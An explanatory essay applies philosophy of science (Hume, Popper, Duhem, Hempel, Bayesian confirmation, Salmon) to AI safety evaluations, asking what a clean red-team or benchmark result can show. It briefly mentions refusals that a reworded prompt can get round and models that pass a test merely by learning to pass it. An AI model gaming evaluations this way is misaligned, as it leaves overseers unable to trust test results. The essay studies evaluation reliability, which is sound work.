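# Falsification and confirmation as aims of empirical testing, and what they mean for AI safety evaluation

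## What are falsification and confirmation, and why does the difference matter for safety tests?

An empirical test falsifies a claim when its result contradicts the claim, and confirms it when the result gives the claim some support, short of proof. Philosophers of science disagree about whether tests ever confirm anything, and therefore about what scientists should hope to get from an experiment. The disagreement matters for AI safety because developers often find nothing wrong when they test their models before release.

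Suppose a developer tests a language model with 520 adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to draw out harmful content. The model produces none, and the developer would like to say that the model is safe to release. AdvBench, a public set of such prompts, has 520 of them, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses that size to work out how much a result with no failures can show. The developer has seen how the model responds to 520 prompts, but wants to make a claim about requests that users have not yet typed. The dispute over confirmation is largely about what, if anything, justifies inferring that claim from the test results.

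### From observed cases to unobserved ones

In a deductive inference, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else is true. But as the American philosopher Wesley Salmon explains in *The Problem of Induction*, the conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises. An inductive inference goes beyond its premises, so its conclusion can be false even when its premises are true. In Salmon's example, every black ball drawn from an urn so far has tasted of licorice, and someone concludes that all the black balls in the urn taste of licorice. There could still be a tasteless black ball at the bottom.

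This becomes a deduction if we add the premise that any two balls in the urn that share a colour also share a flavour. The conclusion then follows, but only someone who already has grounds for that premise can rely on it. Likewise, the developer's argument for safety would be valid if we added the premise that the model will treat every request in use as it treated these 520, but that premise is exactly what is in doubt. Kaur calls such a premise a linking assumption, and shows that without one a clean benchmark result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in use.

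The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* that experience cannot justify such a premise, or any other inference from the observed to the unobserved. He allowed two kinds of reasoning, demonstrative reasoning and reasoning from experience. Demonstrative reasoning establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. For example, we can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every way except that it tastes of salt. Reasoning from experience always assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using it to prove that assumption is circular.

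Salmon illustrates the circular reasoning with a crystal gazer who defends his method by looking into the ball and predicting that crystal gazing will succeed from now on. A scientist who defends induction by citing its past successes faces the same objection. So does a developer who says that earlier models passed this test and then behaved well in use. The developer's point is sensible, but it is another inference from past cases to the next one.

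Salmon considers two meanings of the claim that past cases make a conclusion probable, if not certain. If "probable" means "true most of the time", the claim is itself a prediction about how often inductive inferences will succeed, so Hume's argument still applies. If it means "rational to believe on the evidence", inductive conclusions are probable almost by definition, because relying on such evidence is part of what people mean by being rational, but this leaves open whether such beliefs will tend to be true.

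Hume wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience, but he wanted to know what that authority rests on. His argument counts equally against every inference from experience, so it gives the developer no reason to trust 520 prompts less than five million, or a careful test more than a sloppy one. Hume saw a version of this puzzle. People draw a conclusion from a hundred uniform cases that they would never draw from one, although the hundred are no different from the one, and he could find no reasoning that accounts for it. Anyone who thinks that more tests, or better tests, are worth more has to explain why.

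### Proving and refuting a general claim

Deduction allows a tester to refute a general claim. No finite run of white swans proves that all swans are white, since the claim also covers swans that nobody has looked at, but one black swan refutes it. If the claim were true, this bird would be white. The bird is not white, so the claim is false. Logicians call this form of deductive argument *modus tollens*. Similarly, 520 clean responses don't prove that "this model never produces harmful output", but a single harmful one would have refuted the claim.

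The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. For example, the claim that some prompt can make the model produce harmful output is proved by one success, but no number of failed attempts can refute it. The developer's phrase "safe to release" doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because a developer may call a model safe enough while expecting it to fail occasionally.

Each of the 520 clean responses removes one way for the general claim to be false, but this does little to show that the claim is true. The textbook chapter *Induction and Confirmation* makes the same point about black ravens. If the generalisation covers an unlimited number of cases, checking some of them does not reduce the number that remain. Even if the number is finite, ruling out one raven as a counterexample does not, by itself, tell us anything about the colour of the next. The developer needs an inference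 to the next case, which the chapter calls projection, and gains little from knowing only that 520 particular prompts can no longer be counterexamples.

A language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so the problem arises even before anyone writes a new one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful queries. With one output per query, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, responded harmfully to 1.6% of them, or about five, so a tester who stopped there would have found little harm. With 10,000 outputs per query, 74% of the queries, or about 230, produced at least one harmful output. An automated judge scored the outputs, and over that many, even rare misjudgements could add to the count. The higher figure may therefore be somewhat inflated, though it would take a great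 deal of misjudgement to explain the whole difference.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do (its capabilities), or what it tends to do, to judge its risk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophers, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried", though it is unclear what trying means for a machine. Under this definition, a system that fails a task in a test may still have the ability to do it.

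"Tends to do" refers to propensity, and a test of propensity can look quite different. One item in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a model a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. No choice is correct, since the item measures how strongly the model avoids risk. Evaluators have so far concentrated on capabilities, but the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests that they consider propensities too, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes.

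Given this distinction, the developer's clean result could mean that the model does not know how to do the harmful things the prompts asked for, or that it knows and refuses. If it refuses, anyone who finds a wording that gets round the refusal can still obtain the knowledge. Tests like the 520 prompts therefore mostly provide evidence about propensity, and a developer who wants to claim that the model *cannot* help someone build a weapon needs to make a serious effort to elicit that ability in testing. A low score on a capability test can be misread in a similar way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* gives the example of a model with excellent communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which may do badly at persuasion tasks for reasons unrelated to skill.

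Evaluators can use several methods for either purpose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the main ones. A benchmark is a standard test that scores systems on a fixed set of tasks. In red teaming, people or automated systems search for inputs that make the system being tested misbehave, adapting their attacks to that system. A human trial, or uplift study, compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. By these definitions, the 520-prompt test is a benchmark, because although it uses hostile prompts like those in red teaming, it does not adapt them to the model's responses.

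### Three questions about a test

A developer who says, "We tried hard to break the model and failed, so it is safe to release," has answered three questions at once, and each needs a separate answer.

Choosing what the tester should aim at is part of designing a test. A red team tries to make the model fail, whereas someone giving a sales demonstration tries to show it working. The tester's aim does not determine the result's value as evidence, because someone can try to refute a claim and still believe that failing to refute it would support it.

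Kaur gives three conditions for inferring how a model will behave in use from how it behaves in a test. There must be enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. The test inputs must represent the inputs the model will meet in use. And the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the particular prompts tested, so that a pass shows more than that the model has learned to pass the test. Even a hard-working red team can fall short on any of these conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

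What a test result justifies doing depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the evidence, so two regulators who agree about all the evidence could still decide differently. Under the rule Kaur sets out, a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should allow release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. A regulator who thinks it is only twice as bad can accept odds of 1 to 2.

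A decision doesn't have to wait for conclusive evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out from their pre-release tests in 2025 that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The tests hadn't shown that the models would give such help either, and the companies released them with additional safeguards. Some developers now set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

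### The two positions

The two camps disagree most sharply about whether passing a test supports a hypothesis, and therefore about whether a developer may offer a test that found no problems as a reason to expect good behaviour in use.

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science has to do without induction. In Salmon's account of his view, theorists propose bold conjectures and experimenters try to refute them in every way they can. They deduce a prediction from a conjecture and a statement of the starting conditions. If the prediction fails, and the starting conditions were as stated, the conjecture is false. If the prediction succeeds, the conjecture has survived the test, but it is neither proven nor more probable. Popper did prefer some surviving conjectures to others, based on how well they had stood up to tests so far, which he called their corroboration.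 On this view, the 520 prompts were a failed attempt to refute the claim that the model is safe. The developer may report that and should look for harder prompts, but may not treat the result as inductive support for a prediction about how the model will behave once people are using it.

Defenders of confirmation hold that a successful prediction supports the claim behind it. This support comes in degrees and never amounts to proof, but with enough of it, of suitable kinds, people are justified in provisionally accepting the claim and acting on it. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, understand the support as a rise in the claim's probability. Salmon agreed with the defenders at least that science needs inferences that go beyond the observations, since a science that only summarised past observations would be useless for prediction. On this view, the 520 clean responses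 can support the claim that the model is safe, but the developer must find out how much support they provide, and it may be very little.

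## Why did Popper want tests to aim at refutation?

Popper's interest in refutation began with the question of what makes a theory scientific. In *Science*, a lecture on his early work, Popper (1962) recalls that when he was a student in Vienna in 1919, his friends admired four new theories: Einstein's theory of gravitation, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". Few people in his circle believed Einstein's theory, but it seemed to him to differ in kind from the other three. It troubled him that supporters of those three found confirmations so easily, seemingly in every newspaper and every patient.

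Popper once described to Adler a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had counted each earlier case as support merely because he could interpret it in the light of the theory, as he could any case. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save a child. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that the murderer needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, while the rescuer needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. If the theory fits either act equally well, seeing one of them is no reason to believe the theory.

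Einstein's theory implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly displaced away from it. The sun's glare normally hides these stars, but astronomers can photograph them during a total eclipse and compare the images with photographs of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and reported the displacement. Popper says that if the stars had clearly stayed in their usual places, the theory would have been refuted. He adds in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the effect if light behaves like a stream of projectiles, so the size of the displacement mattered as well as its existence.

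Popper concluded that people can find confirmations for nearly any theory if they look for them. A confirmation should therefore count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one where, without the theory, we would have expected something incompatible with the theory. Testers also have to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Astrologers avoid the risk of refutation by making their predictions vague. In Popper's view, the early Marxists did make risky predictions, but when these failed, their followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

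In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2024) disputes Popper's picture of Einstein. He argues that Einstein had no special attachment to refutation and used whatever method suited the problem. But even if Norton is right, the eclipse prediction was still risky.

### Falsifiable claims and falsified ones

In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959), Popper calls a theory falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it. A basic statement reports that some observable event happens at a particular place and time, such as "There is a black swan on this pond today." Popper calls the basic statements that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers.

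A potential falsifier need not be true. Popper (1983) insists in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that the definition of falsifiability concerns only the logical relation between statements, so "All swans are white" was falsifiable before anyone had seen a black swan. A theory can also be scientific even if it is false, like Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. Popper did not think unfalsifiable theories were nonsense. He believed that Freud and Adler had seen some important things, which might one day become part of a testable psychology.

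Popper regards a theory as falsified only when testers discover a reproducible effect that conflicts with it, and the hypothesis describing that effect has itself survived tests. One black swan is logically enough to contradict the theory that all swans are white, but scientists also want to know that other people could observe it. A falsification is therefore as fallible as the evidence that the effect is real.

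In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argues that testers should hope to refute a theory because we learn from our mistakes. In his view, no test can make a theory even probable, but a test can reveal an error, and finding the error helps people understand the problem and propose a better solution. If he is right about what tests can do, a tester who hopes for agreement is hoping for a result that has little value and is too easy to get.

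### Why high probability cannot be the aim

In Popper's terminology, a theory has more content the more possible observations it rules out. "Every planet moves in an ellipse" has more content than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because a non-elliptical orbit of any planet would refute it. The claim about every planet is also less probable, because it can't be true unless the claim about Mars is, whereas Mars could move in an ellipse while Venus did not. No evidence can make the claim about every planet more probable than the claim about Mars.

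Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, takes this to show that scientists can't be aiming at high probability. "If you value high probability, you must say very little," he writes, and adds that saying nothing would be better still. The developer from the opening example could say with near certainty that the model produced nothing harmful in response to 520 particular prompts. The claim that it will never produce anything harmful is much less probable but would be much more useful if true.

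Popper's main opponent here was the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had written a treatise on probability. Keynes held that support for a hypothesis depends on how many instances there are and how they resemble or differ from one another, not on whether someone proposed it before or after examining the evidence. He called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Popper replied that this view makes it hard to see why anyone should propose theories at all. If scientists want the most secure knowledge available, and successful predictions add nothing special, they could stop at their observations.

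The argument from content shows that probability can't be the only aim, but not that scientists should be indifferent to it. A person could want an informative theory and still prefer the more probable of two equally informative ones. But Popper had another argument, a version of Hume's.

Suppose a physicist says that Schrödinger's theory of quantum mechanics is probable, meaning that it will probably go on holding up. Her statement also goes beyond the observations, so it needs a justification. If she says the statement is certain, she is claiming to know something about the world that experience has not established. If she says it is only probable, that new claim needs its own justification, and so on without end. A general principle of induction doesn't help. Either experience refutes the principle every time a theory inferred with its help turns out to be false, or experience can't refute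 it and she has to accept an irrefutable claim about the world on no evidence. A defender could weaken the principle so that it supports only probable conclusions. It would then survive such failures, but the regress would start again.

### Degrees of corroboration

In Popper's view, passing a test corroborates a theory more if the theory is easier to refute, so the number of tests passed does not alone determine how well corroborated it is. He thought Robert Millikan's value for the electron's charge was better corroborated than the claim that all crows are black, although there have presumably been far more sightings of black crows than measurements of that charge. Millikan's claim is easier to refute because it gives a precise value.

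In his sense, a test is severe if the theory leads us to expect a result that would be unlikely given only our background knowledge, which is what we accept apart from the theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defines severity differently, by how probably the test would have exposed the claim if it were false. Popper turned his own idea into a formula for the degree to which evidence e corroborates a hypothesis h, given background knowledge b:

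C(h,e,b) = [p(e|hb) − p(e|b)] / [p(e|hb) − p(eh|b) + p(e|b)]

Here p(e|hb) is the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and the background knowledge, p(e|b) is its probability given the background knowledge alone, and p(eh|b) is the probability of both the evidence and the hypothesis given the background knowledge. C is −1 if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, and 0 if the hypothesis makes no difference to the probability of the evidence.

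Suppose a bold hypothesis implies the result, so that p(e|hb) = 1. Because the hypothesis is bold, its probability given background knowledge is close to 0, and so is p(eh|b). If the result had a probability of 0.1 without the hypothesis, C is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If the result had a probability of 0.9 without it, C is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. The prediction is correct in both cases, but in the second case nearly everyone would have made it without the hypothesis.

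Popper built his preference for bold claims into his measure of corroboration. The highest score a hypothesis h can get from any evidence is 1 − p(h|b), where p(h|b) is its probability before the test, given background knowledge b. A claim that was 95% probable before the test can therefore never score above 0.05.

He also held that the first few successes count for much more than later ones of the same kind, unless a later success comes from a new field. The formula gives this result if earlier successes become part of the background knowledge, because testers then expect the next success anyway. Hume was puzzled about why a hundred uniform cases should count for more than one. Popper can answer that mostly they shouldn't, and that a test of a different kind is worth more than another repetition. But testers who expect the next result because of the earlier ones seem to be reasoning inductively,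 which Popper says nobody needs to do.

C isn't a probability, though it looks like one. Popper proves this with the example of a coloured counter that is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow. Suppose we learn that it is blue or yellow. The probability that it is blue or green is still one half, and so is the probability that it is blue or red, so each claim has a C of 0. If both claims are true, the counter must be blue, and the probability of blue has risen from a quarter to a half. The formula gives this combined claim a C of 0.4. Two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone, so a measure that ranks the combination higher can't be a probability.

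Suppose instead that we learn only that the counter is not yellow. The probability that it is blue rises from a quarter to a third, while the probability that it is not red falls from three quarters to two thirds. "Not red" is still twice as probable as "blue", although it has lost support and "blue" has gained it. C reflects these changes in support, since it is positive for "blue" (about 0.17) and negative for "not red" (about −0.09). Popper was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had equated a hypothesis's degree of confirmation with its probability on the evidence.

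The example doesn't count against measuring support by the *rise* in a hypothesis's probability, as many Bayesians do. C is positive exactly when the evidence raises that probability, and Popper describes support as essentially a measure of the rise. He and a Bayesian can therefore often agree about which results support a theory, but not about whether those results are a reason to expect it to succeed next time.

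In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper called corroboration a report on a theory's past performance, not a prediction of its future performance. As he had already explained in the earlier book, a theory's corroboration follows logically from the theory and the test results that scientists have accepted so far, so every statement of it needs a date. "Well corroborated up to yesterday" stays correct even if the theory fails today. Because such a statement doesn't cover untested cases, it avoids the regress that Popper found in calling theories probable. But Salmon can then ask what reason corroboration gives us to rely on the theory's next prediction. Popper admitted to a faith in the regularity of nature and thought practical action hardly conceivable without it. He called that faith metaphysical and declined to argue for or against it.

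Popper did not think any formula could fully express how hard testers had tried to refute a hypothesis. An easy test gets a low score because the hypothesis was likely to pass anyway, but no probability measures how ingenious an attempted refutation was. He therefore added that C should be read as a degree of corroboration only if the evidence reports the results of sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis.

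### When a prediction fails

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a failed prediction counts against a theory only in combination with the other assumptions used to make the prediction. These are called auxiliary assumptions. To predict what the eclipse plates would show, astronomers needed Einstein's theory, but they also had to assume, among other things, that the telescope's optics had not shifted between the eclipse and the comparison photographs. If the theory and the auxiliary assumptions together imply a result that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but the failed prediction doesn't show which one.

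Astronomers faced this choice when Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated using Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets pulling on Uranus. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but there was no such planet. Einstein's theory eventually explained the oddity, so in that case astronomers had to reject Newton's theory.

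Popper accepted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". A defender can always add an *ad hoc* assumption (one made up to save the theory), change the meaning of a term, question the experimenter's reliability, or say that a cleverer theorist will one day remove the difficulty. Sometimes the defender is right, and an AI developer who blames a bad result on a faulty test may be right too. Since logic can't exclude these moves, Popper proposed to exclude the harmful ones by rules of method, which he compared to the rules of chess. The highest rule is that no other rule may protect a scientific statement against falsification.

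Popper's rule is that scientists may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. Le Verrier's unknown planet meets this rule because observers could work out from it where to look. Vulcan also meets it, although observers searched for Vulcan and did not find it. Popper also lets testers dismiss a single observation as an error if nobody can repeat it.

Popper's example of an unacceptable rescue was the contraction hypothesis in physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving bodies contract in their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Popper objected that this restored the agreement between theory and experiment without adding any new testable consequences. He later accepted the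 philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's correction that the hypothesis was testable, though less so than Einstein's special relativity. Whether a rescue is *ad hoc* is therefore a matter of degree, which makes the rule harder to apply than it first appears.

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists seldom treat failed predictions as Popper recommends, and have good reason not to. They usually take their basic theory for granted and treat a misfit between theory and data as a puzzle. Failure to solve the puzzle counts against the researcher rather than the theory. No theory fits all the data, so if every misfit were a refutation, scientists would always have to reject every theory. In Kuhn's account, they give up a basic theory only when misfits have accumulated and they have a rival to replace it.

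Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, tried to keep Popper's standards while accepting much of Kuhn's account of the history of science. He proposed that scientists should judge a whole research programme, which is a series of theories with a "hard core" of assumptions that its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures that have already happened. This proposal extends Popper's rule about auxiliary assumptions from a single change to a series of changes, and it explains why astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. It doesn't tell scientists when to abandon a programme, because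 a degenerating programme may always recover.

Norton makes a related complaint, that falsificationism fails to describe successful science. When sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published long, careful defences of them, and Norton finds that both defences relied on inductive inference throughout. Popper had already answered objections of this kind by saying that he was proposing rules for science rather than describing what scientists do. He also doubted that studying scientists could settle whether science uses induction, since people have to decide first who counts as a scientist. This makes his view hard to refute by example, which is a little awkward given the importance he placed on refutability. He suggested judging it instead by whether the rules clear up old problems without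 creating new contradictions.

### Refuting a claim about probabilities

Duhem's problem arises even for a claim like "all swans are white". Claims about probabilities raise a further difficulty, because no observation contradicts them even if every auxiliary assumption is true. A fair coin has only about a one in a million chance of landing heads 20 times in a row, but the claim that a coin is fair doesn't rule out such a run. It even implies that one will occur if the tossing goes on long enough. Similarly, even ten harmful responses don't contradict the claim that a model responds harmfully to fewer than one request in 1,000.

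Claims about probabilities are therefore unfalsifiable by Popper's definition, yet physicists test them and reject some. Popper admitted that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his ideas about method. He also saw that, without some restriction, people could use chance to explain anything. Someone could say that particles move at random, and that we live in a very long period in which they have, by coincidence, moved as the law of gravity requires. The chance of this is tiny but greater than zero, so we should expect it to happen in a universe that lasts long enough.

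Popper's solution was another rule of method, which forbids explaining a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. The molecules of a gas could, by chance, all move into one half of their container for a moment. A physicist who saw this could not make it happen again or tell whether it had been a mistake of observation, so it would refute nothing. But if experimenters can produce a deviation from the predicted frequency at will, they should treat the claim about probability as false. Improbability alone proves nothing, since any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses is as improbable as 20 heads, so the rule has to be about deviations in a definite direction.

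Someone still has to decide how improbable a result must be before testers may neglect the possibility of chance. Popper argued that the choice of threshold matters less than it seems when there are enough observations. If we toss a fair coin a million times, the chance that the proportion of heads falls outside the range from 49.84% to 50.16% is about one in 1,000. For a chance of one in a million, the range is only slightly wider, from 49.76% to 50.24%. Under either threshold, a tester who gets 51% heads will reject the claim that the coin is fair.

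With few observations, the verdict can depend on how small a chance the tester chooses to neglect. After 20 tosses, a tester who neglects chances below one in 1,000 will reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair if the same face comes up 18 times or more. A tester who neglects only chances below one in a million cannot reject it with so few tosses, because even the most extreme result, 20 heads or 20 tails, has a chance of about two in a million.

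## How can a successful test confirm a claim?

Popper's rules cover when to reject a claim, but a developer whose model has just passed a test wants to know how much the result strengthens the case that the model is safe. The simplest answer is that each instance of a generalisation supports it. On this view, a black raven supports "All ravens are black", and a refusal supports "The model refuses every request for help with weapons."

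### Instances and ravens

The philosopher Jean Nicod held that a thing confirms "All ravens are black" if it is both a raven and black. In the textbook chapter *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Earman and Salmon explain why this rule fails as it stands. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "Everything that isn't black isn't a raven", since both rule out only ravens that aren't black. Evidence for one should therefore be evidence for the other. But a black raven is not an instance of the second claim, so under Nicod's rule, whether a black raven confirms the claim depends on how the claim is worded.

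We could repair the rule by letting an instance of either wording confirm both. Then a piece of white chalk confirms that all ravens are black, because it is neither black nor a raven. This is the ravens paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel made famous in 1945. It seems to let people gather evidence about ravens without looking at any. By the same reasoning, a tester could support the claim about weapons by finding that requests the model had answered were for cake recipes.

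Hempel accepted that the chalk confirms the claim. He thought this seemed absurd only because we already know that chalk isn't a raven, so checking its colour could not have revealed a counterexample. If we knew only that an object wasn't black, and then found that it wasn't a raven either, we would more readily count the finding as support.

Hempel's own definition was roughly that evidence confirms a generalisation if it guarantees that the generalisation holds for the things the evidence mentions. This works only when the claim and the evidence use the same vocabulary. Under this definition, physicists' reports of what they observe in their instruments can't confirm "Every proton contains three quarks", because those reports don't mention quarks. The same problem arises for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because testers observe the model's answers and have to infer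 its abilities.

### Deducing a prediction

Scientists can use the hypothetico-deductive method to test claims about things nobody can observe. They deduce an observable prediction from a hypothesis, as in Popper's tests, but unlike Popper, they count the hypothesis as confirmed to some degree if the prediction comes true.

Earman and Salmon's example is Boyle's law, which implies that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume if the temperature stays the same. An experimenter starts with a cubic foot of gas at one atmosphere, raises the pressure to two atmospheres, and finds that the gas now fills half a cubic foot. The result agrees with Boyle's law, but it also agrees with a straight-line law on which each extra atmosphere removes half a cubic foot. A third measurement refutes the straight-line law, which implies that the gas will have no volume at three atmospheres. But infinitely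 many other curves pass through all three points, and infinitely many will remain however many measurements the experimenter takes.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest curve, but the method doesn't explain why a simpler hypothesis should be more likely to be true. A developer faces the same difficulty, because "The model can't do this" and "The model can do this, but not with these prompts" both imply that the model will fail the test. If a true prediction were enough to confirm a hypothesis, the model's failure would confirm both.

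Irrelevant additions to a claim cause another problem. Suppose a refusal confirms "The model refuses all such requests." It must also confirm "The model refuses all such requests, and it will rain in Paris tomorrow", because the longer claim implies the same prediction. If evidence for a claim also supports everything the claim implies, the refusal confirms that it will rain in Paris tomorrow. The same steps would let any observation confirm any claim. Hempel avoided this by rejecting the principle that evidence for a claim always supports stronger claims that imply it, but that principle follows from the hypothetico-deductive method.

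The method also cannot handle the claims about probabilities that gave Popper trouble, because such claims make a result probable without guaranteeing it. If vitamin C shortens colds on average, patients who take it will probably recover sooner than a control group, but nobody can deduce that they will. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon also objects that the method ignores how plausible a hypothesis was before the test. He proposes to repair all these faults with Bayes's theorem, a rule for working out how evidence should change a probability.

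### Bayes's theorem

For Bayesians, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Suppose that before testing a model, a developer thinks there is a 20% probability that it has some dangerous capability. This is the prior probability. The test finds the capability in 90% of the models that have it (its detection rate) and wrongly reports it in 5% of the models that lack it (its false-alarm rate). The developer runs the test and gets a null result, meaning that the test doesn't find the capability.

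If these figures hold exactly for 1,000 models, 200 have the capability, and the test misses it in 20 of them. Of the 800 models without it, 760 get a null result. That makes 780 null results, of which 20, or about 2.6%, come from models with the capability. If the detection rate is only 30%, the test misses 140 of the 200 models with the capability, and they make up about 15.6% of the 900 null results. The developer sees the same null result in either case, but it lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 20% to about 2.6% with the better test, and only to about 15.6% with the worse one.

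The same calculation is shorter in odds. If H is the hypothesis, not-H its denial and E the evidence, Bayes's theorem can be written as:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The left side is the odds on the hypothesis after the test. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

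Let H be the hypothesis that the model has the capability. A 20% probability that H is true means odds of 1 to 4. With the better test, a null result has a probability of 10% if H is true and 95% if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.105 and the odds fall to 1 to 38. With the worse test, the ratio is 70% divided by 95%, or about 0.74, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 5.4. If the detection rate were 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, the ratio would be 1 and a null result would leave the odds unchanged. Popper made a similar complaint about Adler, since a theory that fits either outcome equally well gains no support from observing one of them.

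A test can be much more informative when it finds something than when it doesn't. If the test with the 30% detection rate had given a positive result, the likelihood ratio would have been 30% divided by 5%, or 6, and the probability would have risen from 20% to 60%. Repeating a weak test can also help. Eight null results from this test would lower the probability to about 2.1%, slightly lower than a single null result from the better test would. But that figure holds only if each run has an independent 30% chance of finding the capability. If the test misses it because the prompts are wrong for this model, the same prompts will probably miss it again.

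The ravens look less paradoxical in these terms. Suppose there are 1,000 ravens and a million non-black things, and that if "All ravens are black" is false, 100 of the ravens are white. If the claim is false, then, a raven picked at random has a one in ten chance of being white, and a non-black thing picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being a raven. If the claim had a probability of 50% beforehand, picking a black raven raises it to 52.6%, and picking a non-black thing that isn't a raven raises it to 50.0025%. As Earman and Salmon explain, the difference comes entirely from how likely each way of sampling is to turn up a counterexample. So a Bayesian who only wants to support a claim still has reason to test it where it is most likely to fail, as Popper recommended.

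Bayesians can also accept that a refusal raises the probability of "The model refuses all such requests, and it will rain in Paris tomorrow", because they don't have to conclude that it makes rain more probable. In their sense of the word, evidence can confirm a claim and disconfirm something that follows from it. Earman and Salmon show this with a chess tournament in which each of ten players has an equal chance of winning. The five players from out of town are three senior women and two junior men. The five local players are two junior women, one junior man and two senior men. If we learn that a woman has won, the probability that the winner is from out of town rises from 50% to 60%. But the probability that the winner is from out of town *or* a senior falls from 70% to 60%, even though this claim follows from the first.

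### Salmon's prior probabilities

The example gave no basis for its prior probability of 20%, and the result depends on that number. If the developer had started at 50%, a null result from the better test would have left a probability of 9.5% instead of 2.6%. Many Bayesians regard a prior probability as a personal degree of belief, and require only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. Salmon found this "frightening" because it would allow a scientist to give a hypothesis a low prior after a hangover or a quarrel with a lover.

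Salmon had proposed an alternative in *The Foundations of Scientific Inference* (1967). In *Introductory Essay*, written for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Hitchcock (2017) names Salmon's doctoral supervisor, Hans Reichenbach, as the strongest influence on the book. Reichenbach understood probabilities as frequencies, and Salmon applied this to hypotheses. For Salmon, a prior probability is a rough estimate of how often hypotheses of a certain kind have succeeded. Scientists already make such estimates when they judge whether an idea is plausible enough to test.

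Salmon distinguished formal, material and pragmatic grounds for these judgements. Formal grounds concern consistency, including with what scientists already accept. Immanuel Velikovsky's claim that the earth briefly stopped rotating in biblical times is implausible because it contradicts the conservation of angular momentum. Material grounds concern the content of the hypothesis, such as its simplicity or its similarity to something known. When saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, the similarity between rats and people made it more plausible that it could cause cancer in people. Pragmatic grounds concern where a hypothesis came from. Serious scientists have had some success with their hypotheses and cranks have had almost none, so a crank's hypothesis starts with a lower probability.

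On this approach, the developer should base the 20% on how often models of similar size and training have turned out to have the capability. This estimate will be crude, but a crude estimate is often enough. In one of Salmon's examples, a coin lands heads 63 times in 100 tosses. Suppose we had thought it ten times as probable that the coin was fair as that it had a 60% chance of landing heads. The result is about 25 times as probable if the coin is biased, so the biased hypothesis is now about 2.5 times as probable as the fair one. With 315 heads in 500 tosses, the same proportion, it would be about a million times as probable, and almost any starting estimate would lead to the same conclusion. An evaluator with one or two null results from an imperfect test has much weaker evidence, so two reasonable people can reach different probabilities.

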